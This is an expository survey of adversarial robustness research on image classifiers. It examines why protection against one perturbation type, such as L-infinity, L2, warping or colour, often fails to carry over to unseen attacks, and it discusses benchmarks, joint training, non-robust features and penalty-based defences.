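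Raising the L-infinity training budget from 4 to 32 increases UAR against L-infinity attacks from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowers the mean over the unseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. Testing only L-infinity attacks would therefore favour the network that is worse against nearly every other attack. Kang and colleagues suggest that training at large budgets fits L-infinity changes too closely. Lower clean accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained with an L2 budget of 4,800 has even lower clean accuracy but averages 50.5.

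L2 training does better than L-infinity training at fairly large budgets and about as well at smaller ones. For example, a network trained with an L2 budget of 1,200 beats one trained with an L-infinity budget of 8 on both clean accuracy and the unseen mean. This may be because L2 attacks can make large changes in a small area, as snowflakes do, but Kang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Even the best L2 network falls well short of the specialists, which all score above 80 on their own attacks.

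On the 2023 version of the benchmark, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a UA2 (mean accuracy over the eight core attacks) of 1.6. Kaufmann and colleagues trained others at three budgets per norm:

| Training attack and budget | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 2/255 | 69.1 | 6.4 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 63.9 | 7.9 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 54.5 | 10.0 |
| L2, 1 | 69.1 | 6.4 |
| L2, 3 | 62.8 | 12.2 |
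| L2, 5 | 56.1 | 13.9 |

The published figures for the smallest budgets are identical, and L2 training is ahead at the larger ones, as in 2019, so Kaufmann and colleagues recommend it as the baseline. But this advice depends heavily on which attacks are in the suite, since the best L2 network leads only because of the JPEG attack.

### Training on several attacks at once

If protection against one attack doesn't carry over to others, one remedy is to train against several at once. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against L-infinity, L2 and spatial (warping) attacks has 25.7% accuracy under the worst of the three, compared with 7.8% for the best network trained against only one. But it is less accurate on each attack than the network trained against that attack alone, by 23 percentage points for L-infinity, 17 for L2 and 14 for warping.

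Kang and colleagues trained jointly on pairs of attacks, computing both for each image and using the version with the higher loss. Combining L-infinity and L2 attacks took twice the computation of L2 training, but the best mean UAR over the unseen attacks rose only from 50.7 to 50.9.

Joint training did worse on other pairs of attacks. A network trained jointly on L-infinity attacks with a budget of 8 and L1 attacks with a budget of 306,000 had a UAR of 44 against L-infinity and 62 against L1. A network with the same architecture trained on the L1 attack alone scored 59 and 87, respectively. Joint training therefore failed to find a network that was better against both attacks, and an inherent conflict between the two kinds of robustness can't explain its poor result.

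A network trained jointly against L-infinity attacks and elastic warping was less robust to each than a network trained against that attack alone, and the gap was wider at larger budgets. With budgets of 4 for L-infinity and 2 for warping, the joint network had a UAR of 68 against L-infinity attacks and 63 against warping, 4 or 5 points below the networks trained against a single attack at those budgets. With budgets of 16 and 8, its UAR was 69 against L-infinity attacks and 43 against warping, compared with 89 and 91 for the single-attack networks.

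### A case where no classifier can resist both attacks

Better training would not always help. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, describe a simple classification task in which no classifier can resist two particular attacks at once. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
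- Many weak features, x₁ to x_d, each equal yη plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is a small number.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each feature alone barely predicts the label, but their sum averages +300 for one class and −300 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum therefore gives the right label about 99.9% of the time.

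An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature by that amount. This moves the average sum for the positive class from +300 to −300, so a classifier that relies on the sum fails. A classifier that uses only x₀ still works, because 0.06 is far too little to turn +1 into −1. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip x₀ completely, which defeats the classifier that uses x₀, but can change the sum by no more than 2, which would have little effect on the classifier that uses the sum.

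Tramèr and Boneh prove that even a classifier that combines the two kinds of feature can't do better than always guessing the same label. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier has an error rate of at least 50%. The L-infinity attacker can shift the weak features of positive inputs down, so that they look negative while the strong feature usually still looks positive. The L1 attacker can produce the same combination from negative inputs by flipping the strong feature, x₀. The two groups of altered inputs have exactly the same distribution, so any gain in accuracy on one group brings an equal loss on the other. The same argument applies with the labels exchanged.

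Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L-infinity attacks and small rotations or shifts of the image. The weak features now form a grid, and the spatial attacker moves the strong feature to one of N positions, where it is hard to tell from its neighbours. For example, N is 49 for shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction. The average error is again at least 50% minus a term that shrinks as N grows.

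It is less clear how much of this applies to photographs. Tramèr and Boneh say that such distributions are far simpler than real data, and that results about them do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. The proof also requires that the attacks make inputs from different classes indistinguishable. If people can still tell attacked cats from attacked dogs, the pictures still contain the information needed to resist both attacks, and the problem lies in what networks learn from them.

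On real images, Tramèr and Boneh found a smaller loss of robustness from training against several attacks at once. They trained networks either on every attack for each image or only on the attack most harmful for that image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained the second way usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against a single attack.

Results were much worse on MNIST with L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. The network seemed to resist all three kinds of gradient-based attack, but its accuracy was only 52% against attacks that need no gradients. It had learned to resist L-infinity attacks, but against L1 and L2 attacks it had learned to mask its gradients. Adversarial training with strong attacks can therefore produce gradient masking by itself, so a joint defence needs gradient-free tests for every type of attack it is claimed to resist.

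Even a network that resists each attack separately may fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh studied an attacker who splits one budget, for example by using half the permitted pixel change and half the permitted rotation. For linear classifiers, splitting the budget between two norm-bounded attacks is no more effective than using the better of the two, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. Mixing L-infinity changes with rotations did make the attack stronger. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) criticises the split budget as an unreasonable limit on the attacker and studies the sum of the two changes instead. In practice, an attacker could rotate a picture by the full permitted amount and then add the full permitted pixel change.

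Meta Noise Generation, a more elaborate form of joint training, has given better results on unseen attacks. It trains a second network to produce useful training perturbations for a mixture of norm-bounded attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues measured its UA2 at 51.1 on the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark. They describe this as a rise from 21.4 for the best norm-bounded baseline, but their own results include an L-infinity network at 39.8, so the gain is about 11 points. The result still suggests that training on several norms can help against attacks such as snow and wood grain, against which the joint training of 2019 barely helped.

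### Larger networks, more data and pretraining

Some networks without any adversarial training have a higher UA2 than an adversarially trained ResNet-50. These are results from Kaufmann and colleagues for networks released by 2023, in per cent:

| Network | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity attack, 4/255 | UA2 | Worst of the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
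| ConvNeXt-V2-large | None | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2, large | None | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |
| ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ConvNeXt-base | L-infinity, 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
| ViT-base | L-infinity, 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |

ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional design, and ViT-base is a vision transformer. The paper gives two different rows for DINOv2. One table lists 27.7% accuracy under the L-infinity attack and a UA2 of 27.2, and another lists 15.3% accuracy and a UA2 of 27.7. The second row is probably right, because the eight separate accuracies average 27.7 and a further test also found 15.3% under the L-infinity attack.

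A more serious reason to doubt DINOv2's lead is that the UA2 attacks all rely on plain PGD, which missed many of this network's errors in the L-infinity test. The ConvNeXt-V2 result is easier to believe, since plain PGD does reduce that network's accuracy to zero under the L-infinity and JPEG attacks. Yet it keeps 39.1% accuracy under elastic warping, compared with 11.8% for the ResNet-50 trained on L-infinity attacks. A network can therefore resist some warping even if it has no resistance to small pixel changes.

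The adversarially trained ViT-base may be the best of these networks against an informed attacker. Its UA2 is only 1.9 points below DINOv2's, and there isn't the same evidence that the attack's search failed. It also has much higher clean accuracy than the adversarially trained ResNet-50, so cross-attack results can depend heavily on the network. We can't tell from this comparison whether design or training budget caused the difference, because the two networks differ in both.

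Kaufmann and colleagues compared two generations of ConvNeXt to study the effects of size and pretraining. The first generation's UA2 rises from 5.1 with 28 million parameters to 10.6 with 198 million. The second generation's rises from 9.8 to 19.1 at similar sizes. The second generation adds both pretraining on unlabelled images and a new normalisation layer, which rescales the network's internal signals, so the improvement between generations can't be attributed to pretraining alone. Kaufmann and colleagues also found diminishing returns from making the networks larger.

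More training images also help, but how much depends on how the network uses them. In 2019, Kang and colleagues found that training on about a billion extra images raised the mean UAR of a large ResNeXt network, an extension of the ResNet design, from 13.4 to 19.0. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which randomly combines simple alterations of the training images, reached 23.2 with no extra images.

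Extra data seems more useful when combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues compared networks trained on the original images with others trained on a collection about a thousand times larger, made by an image generator. With L-infinity training, the larger collection raised UA2 from 41.5 to 51.5 and clean accuracy from 86.1% to 92.4%. With L2 training, UA2 rose from 45.8 to 51.2 and clean accuracy from 82.3% to 95.2%, so L2 training no longer had an advantage in UA2. However, the networks trained on the larger collection were also trained with half the attack budget, so the extra images may not account for the whole change.

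### Limiting how far the features can move

None of these experiments predicts how a network will do against an attack that nobody has tried. Dai and colleagues derive an upper limit on the extra loss. Their test set T contains every change in the training set S, and more. They divide the network into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier g. The variation of h over T is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images:

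V(h, T) = average over images x of [ maximum over x₁ and x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

The limit on the extra loss is then:

loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

Here σ limits how fast the output of g can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change as that output changes. If σ is 2, ρ is 1 and the variation is 0.2, the loss under the new attacks can be at most 0.4 higher than under the training attacks. This follows because, for each image, the worst member of S and the worst member of T both belong to T, so their features can't be further apart than the maximum in the definition. Multiplying that distance by σ and ρ gives an upper limit on the difference in loss.

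The defender can calculate V(h, S) but not V(h, T), because T is unknown. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function, a rule that limits the variation over T whenever the variation over S is small. Such a rule does not always exist. If S contains only the original image, as in ordinary training, the variation over S is zero for every network, however much the network's output varies under attack. Dai and colleagues prove that a rule exists for norm-bounded attacks when h is linear and its sensitivity doesn't differ too much between directions. Without that second condition, h could respond weakly to most changes in S but strongly to something in T.

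This leads to an extra penalty in the adversarial training loss, equal to a constant λ times the largest feature distance that PGD can find between two attacked versions of the same image. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with training budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. In the last three columns, an image counts only if the model also classifies it correctly under the training attack. In the last column, the model must also classify it correctly under all the other test attacks: L-infinity at 12/255, L2 with a budget of 1, StAdv and recolouring.

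| Training attack | λ | Clean accuracy | Training attack only | With L2, budget 1 | With StAdv | With all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 24.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| L-infinity | 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 24.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| L2 | 0 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 34.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| L2 | 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 40.7 | 34.4 | 11.8 |

The penalty helps most against StAdv, even though training includes no warped images. Accuracy under the training attack barely changes, so a test on that attack alone would not show the improvement. The penalty lowers clean accuracy by 3 points with L2 training and by 10 with L-infinity training. On a larger network, a WideResNet trained on L-infinity attacks, it raised accuracy under all the attacks from 1.1% to 14.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 13 points.

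The penalty seems to do more than make training harsher, since a larger budget gave only slightly more protection and much lower clean accuracy. Dai and colleagues also added the penalty to perceptual adversarial training, which limits attacks by an estimate of how different two images look to a person. With a budget of 0.5, the penalty raised accuracy under the combined attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%, with clean accuracy at 85.1%. Doubling the budget without the penalty gave 27.8%, but clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

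Kaufmann and colleagues tested the same combination against a wider range of attacks, on the 100-class version of their benchmark. Adding the penalty still improved robustness, raising UA2 from 26.2 to 29.5, but clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.4%. Dai and colleagues had found little or no such loss on CIFAR-10.

The theory explains only part of this success. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their limit can be loose and may predict the loss under unseen attacks poorly. Across hundreds of saved ResNet-18 networks, they found that the variation over T stayed within a linear function of the variation over S, with a fairly small slope. This is encouraging, but the measurements covered only L-infinity and L2 changes. It is not yet known whether a similar relationship holds for warping, where the penalty helped most.

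### Refusing to classify

A defence can also decline to classify an image that looks suspicious. Dai and colleagues cite two methods, by Stutz and colleagues (2020) and Chen and colleagues (2022), that combine adversarial training with this option. These methods improve protection against attacks stronger than the L-infinity attacks used in training, including norm-bounded attacks that allow larger perturbations.

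This doesn't establish that detecting attacks transfers better than classifying attacked images correctly, because the two tasks have different standards of success. A system that rejects ten attacked photographs avoids ten wrong labels, which may be enough when a person can check the rejected images. Under UA2, which counts only correct labels, it would score zero on those images. A system that rejected everything would never give a wrong label, so a fair comparison also needs the share of clean images that each system rejects. The attacks must also be adaptive, searching for images that the detector accepts and the classifier mislabels.

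## Why does ignoring one irrelevant feature not always protect against another?

A classifier can tolerate one kind of meaningless change and fail badly on another. *Benign Adversarial Attack* (Sang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) compared how 77 people and a text-recognition network read altered pictures of single letters. Some pictures had white noise, which changes each pixel at random, and others had adversarial changes made by repeated steps of the fast gradient sign method. As the noise grew, people's accuracy dropped sharply while the network's stayed fairly stable. With the adversarial changes, people could still read the letters but the network could not.

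Sang and colleagues suggest that the network recognised the noisy letters from patterns that people can't perceive. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that the training letters already had random noise on them. Either way, tolerance of noise did not protect the network against adversarial changes.

Whether protection carries over depends on which patterns an attack changes and what the network uses instead after training reduces its reliance on one of them.

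### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary training makes networks vulnerable because it rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. They define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the two central quantities are:

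usefulness of f = average over images x of [ y × f(x) ]

robust usefulness of f = average over images x of [ minimum over δ in Δ of y × f(x + δ) ]

Here Δ is the perturbation set. A feature is useful if the first quantity is positive, and robustly useful if the second is positive too. For a useful non-robust feature the second quantity is negative, so an attacker can make the feature point to the wrong class on average.

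Because the second quantity depends on Δ, a feature can be robust to one attack and non-robust to another. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a formula for linear features, which are weighted sums of the pixel values:

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε × (largest change in the sum per unit of budget) / (standard deviation of the sum)

Per unit of budget, an L-infinity attack can change a feature by at most the sum of its weights' absolute values, and an L1 attack can change it by at most the largest absolute weight. In an invented example, one feature reads a single pixel and another adds up 100 pixels, with every weight equal to 1. Both have a usefulness of 0.5, and their standard deviations are 0.25 and 2.5 respectively.

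| Feature | No attack | L-infinity attack, budget 0.03 | L1 attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0.5 | 0.38 | −1.5 |
| Sum of 100 pixels | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.3 |

Training against the L-infinity attack makes the classifier rely on the single pixel, and the L1 attack then defeats the classifier. Tramèr and Boneh use the same conflict to prove that, for some tasks, no single defence works against both attacks.

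### Two experiments on real images

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues first built a version of CIFAR-10 that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they picked another image at random and used 1,000 steps of gradient descent to alter it until both images produced nearly the same activations in the network's last layer before the class scores. They gave the altered image the training image's label, so any patterns left over from the randomly chosen image were unrelated to its new label.

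They then trained a new network on these rebuilt images in the ordinary way, without attacks. For comparison, they rebuilt the images from the features of an ordinary network. All figures are percentage accuracies on the original test images.

| Training images | Training method | Clean images | L2 attack, budget 0.25 | L2 attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
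| Original | Adversarial | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Rebuilt from the adversarially trained network | Ordinary | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Changing the images alone therefore gave the new network some robustness, but much less than adversarial training did. The experiment also doesn't show whether this robustness transfers to other attack families, because both the source network's training and the tests used L2 attacks.

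The second experiment kept only the patterns that people can't see. For each image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class, used PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 to make an ordinary network predict it, and labelled the altered image with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. With randomly chosen targets, a new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When the target was always the next class on the list, accuracy was 43.7%.

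The lower figure is the better evidence. With random targets, an attack may slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, and a network could learn from those. Under the fixed rule, every picture labelled "cat" shows a bird, so a network that learned the visible shapes would classify birds as cats in the test and score close to zero. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the changes with an adversarially trained network instead, accuracy under the fixed rule was 5.8%.

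This may also explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned more from these images were also more vulnerable to attacks computed on the original network, which suggests that they use non-robust features similar to those the original network uses.

Such features also occur outside small pictures of animals and vehicles. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports them in medical images. However, they are useful only on average. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' errors to misleading non-robust features.

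### Adversarial examples with nothing to learn from

Not every attack exploits a useful pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed attacks that fool one CIFAR-10 network but leave others unaffected. Each attack step lowers the sum of the target network's loss for the wrong class and the average loss of ten other networks for the correct class. This favours changes that fool only the target network.

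Nakkiran compared these attacks with ordinary PGD at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. The figures are in per cent.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy on original test images after training on relabelled attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

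The network trained on Nakkiran's images had learned the visible shapes with the wrong labels. When the test labels were shifted by the same rule, it scored 75.9%.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile pattern to exploit. Each picture is all black or all white, with a little noise on each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. It then failed on almost every test image after a change of only 0.01 per pixel. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, so its later weakness came from overfitting.

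Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues' *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) accepts these results and says that the original team never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. It also points out that Nakkiran's attacks don't transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, which strengthens the evidence linking transfer to shared features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of adversarial example and calls attacks like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs".

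If overfitting makes a network oversensitive in every direction, as in the black-and-white task, then stopping training earlier should help against many attacks, including unseen ones. But if the network uses hundreds of separate non-robust features, training it to ignore one gives no reason to expect it to ignore the rest.

### Are these features separate from the meaningful ones?

Goh shows that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature also allows a less interesting case, a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one. The mixture still predicts the label and is easy to attack, although its fragile part carries no information. Engstrom and colleagues reply that such mixtures can't explain the relabelling experiment. They argue that an attack would flip only the useless part, so the new network would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong label.

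Some non-robust features do seem to be connected to robust ones. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) distinguish non-robust features that respond to accidental patterns in a dataset from those that respond to small pieces of something meaningful, such as a cat's whiskers. To look for the second kind, they trained a network on images relabelled at random, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that mainly non-robust features predicted the label. They then tested it on images rebuilt from adversarially trained networks, in which only robust features should predict the label.

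If non-robust features had nothing in common with meaningful ones, the network would have to guess. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, it scored between 21.4% and 23.4%. A control network trained with the fixed relabelling rule scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, barely better than guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11.1%, the control scored between 21.8% and 24.4%. Some non-robust features therefore overlap with meaningful ones, but the CIFAR-10 evidence for this is weak.

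Where a non-robust feature overlaps with a meaningful one, a defence can't suppress the first without affecting the second. For example, noise strong enough to hide a cat's whiskers also hides part of what identifies the animal as a cat. The attacker can also target another small part of the same object, such as the edge of an ear.

Some researchers look for the cause in how networks store features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. A ResNet-18, for example, calculates 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 numbers. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), natural images activate few features at once, so the features interfere little with each other, but an attacker can activate combinations that natural images never produce. Suppose a layer stores three features in a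 plane, as arrows 120 degrees apart. Each unit of feature 2 or feature 3 then lowers the reading of feature 1 by half a unit. Raising both by one unit lowers the reading of feature 1 by a full unit, even if neither is relevant to the class.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. It proposes that adversarial training drops non-robust features, so the model has fewer features to store and they overlap less. It also finds that the dropped features interfered more with other features than the retained ones did. If this is right, training against one attack could weaken other attacks that depend on the same overlaps, but it would not help against an attack that changes a retained feature directly.

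Researchers also dispute whether non-robust features are useful in general. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) points out that Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness only in supervised classification, where a network learns from labelled images. It tests features from four ways of training and argues that a feature is truly useful only if it helps across them, which non-robust features do not. Pretraining without labels is not enough to solve the problem, since DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images and still fails completely against strong L-infinity attacks.

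### What training noise penalises

Ilyas and colleagues expect random noise to disrupt non-robust features more than robust ones, which should make a network depend less on the non-robust ones. How well this works depends on where the noise falls. For a linear model with squared loss, the effect can be calculated exactly.

With weights w, the model's prediction for an input x is w·x, and its loss is (y − w·x)². Suppose the training program adds random noise n to every input, with an average of zero and no connection to the image or its label. The loss becomes:

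(y − w·x − w·n)² = (y − w·x)² − 2(y − w·x)(w·n) + (w·n)²

Averaging over the noise removes the middle term, because w·n averages zero. The last term averages wᵀSw, where S is now the covariance matrix of the noise. This matrix lists how much the noise varies on each input and how the noise on each pair of inputs varies together. The result is:

average loss with noise = (y − w·x)² + wᵀSw

If the noise is independent across inputs, the penalty wᵀSw is the sum of the squared weights, each multiplied by the variance of the noise on its input. An input without noise adds nothing to the penalty, however large its weight.

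*On Regularization Properties of Artificial Datasets for Deep Learning* (2019) credits Bishop with showing that adding equal noise to every input amounts to a general penalty on large weights. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) extends the idea to other random alterations of the training data. In linear regression, each alteration adds a penalty weighted by the covariance of the changes it makes. *The Penalty Imposed by Ablated Data Augmentation* (2020) shows that randomly deleting inputs also adds a penalty, though of a different form.

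An invented classifier with three features shows what can go wrong. Feature 1 is semantic, with a value of 1, and features 2 and 3 are non-semantic, each with a value of 0.1. The weights are 1, 5 and 5, so the margin (the score in favour of the correct class) is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. If an attacker can lower any one feature by 0.2, lowering feature 2 or 3 cuts the margin to 1, while lowering feature 1 cuts it only to 1.8.

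Now add training noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to feature 2 alone. The variance is 0.04, so the current weights incur a penalty of 0.04 × 5² = 1. The model can avoid this penalty in several ways without changing its margin on clean inputs:

| Weights | Clean margin | Margin after attack on feature 2 | Margin after attack on feature 3 | Noise penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
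| 1, 0, 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5, 0, 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If the weight of feature 2 moves to feature 3, the weights become 1, 0 and 10. The model now ignores feature 2, but an attack on feature 3 cuts the margin from 2 to 0 instead of to 1. Someone who tested only the feature with the noise would conclude that the defence had worked perfectly.

The penalty is zero in each of the last three rows, so which one training favours depends on its other properties. If every training example had these same three values, gradient descent starting from the first row would end close to the third. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so most of the missing weight goes to feature 1. The attack on feature 3 therefore works about as well as before.

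The second row becomes more likely if feature 1 is absent from some images, for example because something hides the object. The original model gives those images a score of 1 from features 2 and 3. Keeping that score without feature 2 requires a weight of 10 on feature 3.

Adding noise to both non-semantic features prevents this only if the noise in each varies independently. If both features receive the same random value, the penalty is 0.04 × (w₂ + w₃)². Weights of 5 and −5 then make the penalty zero, but an attacker who lowers feature 2 by 0.2 and raises feature 3 by 0.2 reduces the score by 2.

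Adversarial training has the same limitation. If the training attack can change only feature 2, training penalises only the weight on that feature. Training against an attack that can move the input in every direction works much better, as Ilyas and colleagues show for two classes with Gaussian distributions. When the features are uncorrelated, ordinary training gives each feature a weight equal to its class mean divided by its variance.

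Suppose one input has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The two separate the classes equally well, but their weights (mean divided by variance) are 1 and 10. Shifting the second input by 0.2 therefore cancels the average score of 2. Training against L2 attacks has the same effect as adding variance to every input, with more added as the attack budget grows. At one training strength, the formula for this effect gives variances of about 1.19 and 0.14, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The same shift then removes 0.15 from an average score of 0.91.

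L2 training would reduce the weight of any other input with a small mean and a small variance in the same way, even if the defender had never thought of it, so a model that learns to ignore one irrelevant feature sometimes ignores others too. But this benefit depends on the L2 norm. A feature that changes a lot when the picture warps can still be stable under small L2 changes, and L2 training then creates no pressure to reduce its weight.

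These formulas hold only approximately for deep networks. For small noise, the gradient of the network's output at each image replaces w, and the network's curvature adds another term. The gradient differs from image to image and may not predict the effect of a large warp or colour shift well.

### When resisting one attack makes another harder to resist

Ignoring one kind of change can also make a network more sensitive to another, even when no substitute feature is involved. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) analyses this for small pixel changes and colour changes. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A small L2 attack with budget ε can raise the loss by about ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. A colour attack can move the image only within a limited set of directions, the subspace V, so only the part of g that lies in V matters. The network is insensitive to small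 colour changes only if g is at right angles to V.

The gradient can't simply be zero, because the network has to respond to the object in the picture. Xie and colleagues represent this by a direction u that matters for the task, and require the product g·u to be at least C. For L2 attacks, the shortest gradient that meets this requirement has length:

without colour insensitivity: C / ‖u‖

with colour insensitivity: C / dist(u, V)

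Here dist(u, V) is the distance from the tip of u to the nearest point of V. Let V be the horizontal axis of a plane, with u = (3, 4) and C = 20. The length of u is 5, so the shortest gradient g with g·u = 20 has length 20/5 = 4, namely (2.4, 3.2). Its horizontal part of 2.4 leaves the network sensitive to colour. Removing that part while keeping g·u = 20 requires the gradient (0, 5), which has length 5. The network then resists small colour changes, but a small L2 attack can do 25% more damage.

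The increase in the minimum gradient length depends on the angle between u and V. At 90 degrees there is no increase, because the task direction has no colour component. At 30 degrees, the minimum length doubles. If u lies entirely within V, as when colour alone separates two classes, no gradient can meet both requirements.

This result limits what the best possible network can achieve, but it doesn't show that training gets near that limit. A network whose gradient is much longer than necessary could become less sensitive to both attacks at once. The analysis also covers only small changes, whereas colour attacks often make large ones.

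Xie and colleagues respond to the conflict by giving different attacks different parts of the network. Their defence, Threat-Aware Frequency Decoupling (TaFD), uses the fact that small pixel attacks mostly add fine detail, while colour attacks change broad areas. It works as follows:

1. During training, compute how the energy of each known attack's images is distributed over coarse and fine patterns, in brightness and in colour.
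2. Sort the attacks into six groups with similar distributions.
3. Train a small classifier to recognise which group an image belongs to.
4. At several layers of the main network, use the predicted group to choose a filter over coarse and fine patterns, and pass the result through a block of weights reserved for that group.

The table compares TaFD with several other methods, all trained on the same seven attacks, two norm-bounded and five based on colour. Results are for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, in per cent. The L-infinity attack has a budget of 8/255, and ACE applies an optimised colour filter. RAMP trains on several norms, MNG stands for Meta Noise Generator, and Mean-AT averages the losses from all seven attacks.

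| Defence | Clean images | L-infinity attack | ACE colour attack | Mean of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 51.3 | 25.5 | 2.9 | 13.3 |
| MNG | 71.7 | 4.7 | 30.3 | 22.6 |
| Mean-AT | 73.5 | 7.3 | 30.3 | 25.6 |
| TaFD | 76.9 | 13.6 | 37.4 | 31.9 |

RAMP resists the L-infinity attack but almost completely fails against the colour filter (ACE), and MNG does the reverse. TaFD is more balanced, although RAMP has nearly twice its accuracy under the L-infinity attack. This pattern fits the predicted conflict, but it does not hold in every setting. With the same architecture on CIFAR-10, RAMP scores 3.3% against L-infinity and 38.4% against ACE, so which attack a defence resists depends on the dataset or the details of training. TaFD's lead in mean accuracy also varies, and on Tiny-ImageNet with a ResNet-34 its 12.2% is below MNG's 14.1%.

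Separate blocks of weights seem to account for more of the gain than the frequency filters. TaFD's mean on CIFAR-100 falls from 31.9% to 26.0% without any grouping of attacks, but only to 29.4% with grouping and no frequency filters.

An attacker could try to send an image to the wrong block. Xie and colleagues tested attacks that aimed to mislead both the group classifier and the main network. Some attacks cut the group classifier's accuracy to almost zero, but none reduced robust accuracy below its level under the standard attack. This is limited evidence of robustness because the two aims can conflict, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, so the combined attack may miss images that would fool the network. The attacks also have to approximate gradients for the choice of block, since that step has no usable ones. A stronger test would attack the image through each of the six blocks in turn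 and add a search that needs no gradients.

The results also don't measure robustness to unseen attacks, because TaFD trains on every attack in the test. A second experiment adds the spatial attack StAdv and an attack that uses a generative model, but Xie and colleagues include both in training. If a new attack resembled none of the six groups, TaFD would still have to assign it to one of them, and the experiments don't show how that group's block would perform.

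### When protection should carry over

The training changes need to cover the directions that the new attack uses. For the linear model with noise, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes this precise. If an attack shifts the input by d, then:

(w·d)² ≤ (wᵀSw) × (dᵀS⁻¹d)

The left side is the square of the change in the score. The first factor on the right is the noise penalty, which training keeps small. The second is large when the noise barely moves the input in the direction of d. Suppose the penalty is 0.25 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 on feature 2 and 0.02 on feature 3. Shifting feature 2 by 0.2 can change the score by at most 0.5, while the same shift of feature 3 can change it by up to 5. If feature 3 has no noise, the penalty doesn't limit how much shifting it can change the score.

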